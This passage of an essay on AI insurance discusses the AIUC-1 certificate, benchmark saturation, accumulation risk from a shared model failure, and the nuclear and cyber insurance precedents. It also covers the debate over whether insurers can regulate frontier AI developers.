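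This certificate does well on several of the five tests. It lasts as long as a typical insurance policy, and outsiders examine the running system as well as the paperwork. Data leaks and false answers are also the kinds of failure that lead to ordinary claims.

It is much weaker on the dangers that the frontier pledges address. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the two controls on harm to society, one for cyberattacks and one for catastrophic misuse. Both require a company to "implement or document guardrails". Under a literal reading of that wording, a company could comply by writing its guardrails down. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of those requirements. He also warns that a certificate with a vague scope, such as "the agent", usually won't cover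 what the buyer uses.

AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants pass, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, and these roles could conflict. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* summarises co-founder Rajiv Dattani's answer as the tester having "skin in the game", because AIUC faces the resulting claims if it passes a bad agent.

AIUC has a financial stake in what happens after an audit, unlike an ordinary auditor, who gets paid regardless. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers put up the capital. Those insurers pay most of the claims. AIUC's main risk is that they stop backing it after a bad year, which is a serious threat to a start-up but less direct than paying the claims itself.

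Nobody outside the market can yet show that certified agents cause fewer losses. Leung and colleagues found no published record of how claims developed over time for any of the specialist AI insurance products they studied. The AIUC-1 standard also covers agents that companies put to work, but several of the 2026 break-ins involved models that their developers were still testing, which a certificate for a finished product wouldn't cover.

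### Why test scores don't separate good risks from bad

An insurer without claims data might try to use test results instead. According to The Royal Gazette, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked whether insurers should study lawsuits to estimate the frequency and size of claims, or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

Gallagher Re's June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, argues that the usual benchmarks are inadequate for underwriting, partly because the best models now score almost full marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). When several models score between 95% and 98%, an insurer can learn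 almost nothing from the gap between them about who will have more claims.

Harder tests would spread the scores out again but solve only part of the problem. A benchmark measures how well a model does a task, but an insurer wants to know how often the model fails, how badly, and whether it fails everywhere at once. The report also points out that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. No fixed set of questions can cover everything users might type.

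*Anthropic's Fourth Way*, by Pocock, takes its title from Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to its Mythos model. Pocock asks what it means for insurers when outside evaluators can't examine the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, but he thinks insurers need wider access. Mixides (2026) quotes him in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." He expects insurers to add a charge for uncertainty or to treat a developer's size and brand as a sign of safety.

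Pocock probably overstates this. Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it, so the expected loss may fall while the uncertainty rises, and the premium could rise or fall. Insurers have also priced new risks with very little data before. But he is right that better evidence would be worth paying for, and it needn't be expensive. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. In the invented example, a test could cost 50 times as much and still cost less than the $357,000 a year that the developer would save by convincing its insurer.

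### One failure, a hundred claims

Accumulation risk, the main reason insurers keep their limits low, is harder to deal with than poor benchmarks. If an insurer sells the same policy to 100 businesses that use AI, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million loss, the average cost is $100 million a year, whatever causes the losses.

If the businesses fail independently, the insurer can expect about two claims a year. In more than 99 years out of 100 it will have six or fewer, costing at most $300 million. If instead all 100 rely on the same model, and only a flaw in that model can cause a loss, the insurer has no claims in 98 years out of 100. In the other two, all 100 businesses claim at once and the insurer owes $5 billion.

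| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Typical year | About two claims | No claims |
| Bad year | Six claims, $300 million | 100 claims, $5 billion |

The shared failure makes each policy much more expensive because the insurer needs investors who are prepared to lose $5 billion. If they want an extra 8% a year, the insurer must pay them $400 million annually, or $4 million per policy. That is ten times the charge for uncertainty in the first example. It raises the premium from $2 million to about $7.1 million, which few businesses would pay for $50 million of cover.

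Real portfolios lie between these extremes, since businesses use different models in different ways. But the evidence suggests that insurers haven't solved the problem. Leung and colleagues compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers had made public by May 2026. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations, the product had no bearing on the threat or there was too little evidence. Of the remaining 461, insurers claimed to cover 243 and excluded 91, while 127 were unclear.

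The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product's marketing named it. The contracts may cover less, so 243 is an upper limit. They found no product that covers the failure of a shared model across many insured businesses. Even AIUC's policy, which they credit with covering 44 of the 55 threats, is unclear on whether it covers this.

They explain this with a standard list of what makes a risk insurable. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent, limited in size and not caused deliberately by the customer, and the premium should be affordable. The failure of a widely used model is random enough, and customers don't cause it. But the losses aren't independent, they have no obvious maximum, and a premium that reflected the worst case would be more than anyone would pay. The researchers expect insurers to respond first by capping what they pay for any one AI provider's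 failure, which would protect the insurers more than their customers.

A follow-up study by the same group, summarised in the paper, compared the products with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products cover "model drift", in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but the incident records contained no cases of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent danger, but only three products cover it. Insurers may be covering the risks they know how to describe. The records could also be missing cases of drift, because it is a slow decline that rarely makes the news.

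Accumulation also changes who benefits from a developer's safety commitments. In the example, halving the chance of the shared failure saves the customers' insurers $50 million a year on average. If the developer has one $50 million policy of its own, the same improvement saves its insurer only $0.5 million. The customers' insurers therefore have the strongest financial interest in the developer's promises, but they have no contract with it. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that developers' contracts often limit what they owe their customers. Much of the loss would therefore stay with those customers and their insurers. These insurers could charge less to businesses that use a well-tested model, but they would need a way to tell which models are well tested.

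### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power shows that safety inspections can affect insurance premiums even when accidents are rare and very costly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators. It grades the plants, and the grades affect the premiums operators pay to their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

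These grades pass the five tests quite well. Experts who know the work assign them on site, they differ between plants, and they cover what causes accidents. The operators also have a strong reason to be honest with each other, because they share each other's losses.

Insurers estimated nuclear risk well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report of the time put it at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 90 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four or five years, and the government's implies one about every 220 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. Trout adds that critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers much of the credit.

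It is hard to say how much credit they deserve. The federal government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and operators knew that another accident might end their industry. Any of these could explain much of the improvement.

The precedent fits AI imperfectly in other ways. A reactor changes little from one inspection to the next, whereas a developer may release several models in a year. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of shutdowns. A separate pool of insurers covers harm to the public, and a federal cap on operators' liability limits those claims. A developer that causes a disaster may lose very little of its own property, so an AI mutual would have to insure mostly harm to other people, with no cap on liability unless Congress created one.

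### The mixed record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers technology closer to AI, and its record is less encouraging. For years, insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which companies described their own security. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some controls that every customer must have, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

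Riedenstein says the insurers' caution in the 2010s helped make such controls normal. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should do the same for AI by demanding safeguards and charging less to companies that have them. Neither source gives figures showing that insured companies had fewer break-ins than similar uninsured ones. Companies also had other reasons to adopt these controls, including the attacks themselves.

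Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable, which shows that insurers can price the risk as a whole. They may not have reduced that risk, since they can also become profitable by raising prices, lowering limits or excluding the worst losses.

Insurers sometimes made security worse. After a break-in, some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating written evidence of negligence. This reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to learn what had gone wrong. Trout reports this even though he favours a large role for insurers. He thinks the only real remedy is for lawmakers to require more disclosure and make it clearer who is liable.

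A developer's safety framework is more like the old questionnaire than the scan, because the company describes its own precautions and the insurer has to decide whether to believe it. An AI insurer would need continuing access to the developer's monitoring logs or test results to get the equivalent of a scan, and none of the shared pledges promises insurers that access.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

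Any plan for insurers to supervise AI developers has to deal with moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. In the invented example, a control that halves the 2% chance of a $50 million loss saves an uninsured developer $500,000 a year on average, so the developer would pay up to that much for it. A fully insured developer saves nothing by adding the control if its insurer checks nothing, but saves about $714,000 a year if the insurer checks and gives the full discount, so insurance could lead to either more care or less.

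*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a general theory on this comparison. Insurers reduce harm when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. This is most likely when companies took too little care before they were insured. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care because they are racing for a very large market, and because each pays for its own safety research while competitors share the benefits. Young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters, and a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little financial reason to prevent it.

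He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers can go elsewhere if a product harms them, but outsiders have no such power over the developer. His view also avoids part of the pricing problem. Even if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it can charge developers more as their activity increases, which gives them all a reason to slow down.

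Trout now works for AIUC, which would profit if governments took his advice, though he did the research before joining and the company didn't pay for it.

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, is the best-known statement of the sceptics' case. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. But according to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have also failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate, and underpriced policies to win customers. Some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

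Competition between insurers could cause the same trouble in AI. If one insurer requires a costly test before it will cover a developer and a rival doesn't, the developer can go to the rival. There are so few frontier developers that an insurer would be very reluctant to lose one as a customer. An insurer that pays for safety research also can't stop its rivals from using the results.

Schwarcz has since applied these doubts to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025), a paper with Josephine Wolff that draws on the history of cyber insurance. According to Trout, the paper argues that liability insurers probably won't set prices that reward developers for making AI safer. The argument looks strong for the current market, where premiums for a frontier developer are tiny compared with the cost of delaying a model, and insurers have little data and less access.

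The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Trout agrees that the market won't do this by default. He wants governments to consider requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, through a mutual or one specialised insurer, and to stop them from meeting the requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A single insurer wouldn't be tempted to compete by being lenient, but developers would have nowhere else to go if its rules were bad or its prices too high.

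Legal liability would have to come before insurance. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law does. A developer that expects to win every lawsuit has no reason to buy cover, however much damage its models do. Trout would make developers pay for certain catastrophes without proof that they were careless, which goes further than current negligence law. Insurers would then gain less from hiding evidence and more from preventing accidents.

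A mutual might also face fewer antitrust problems than the standards authority developers are planning. Trout points out that a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already shields insurers from much of antitrust law. The act doesn't protect boycotts, so members couldn't arbitrarily shut out a rival, but they could still make every member keep the promises it had signed.
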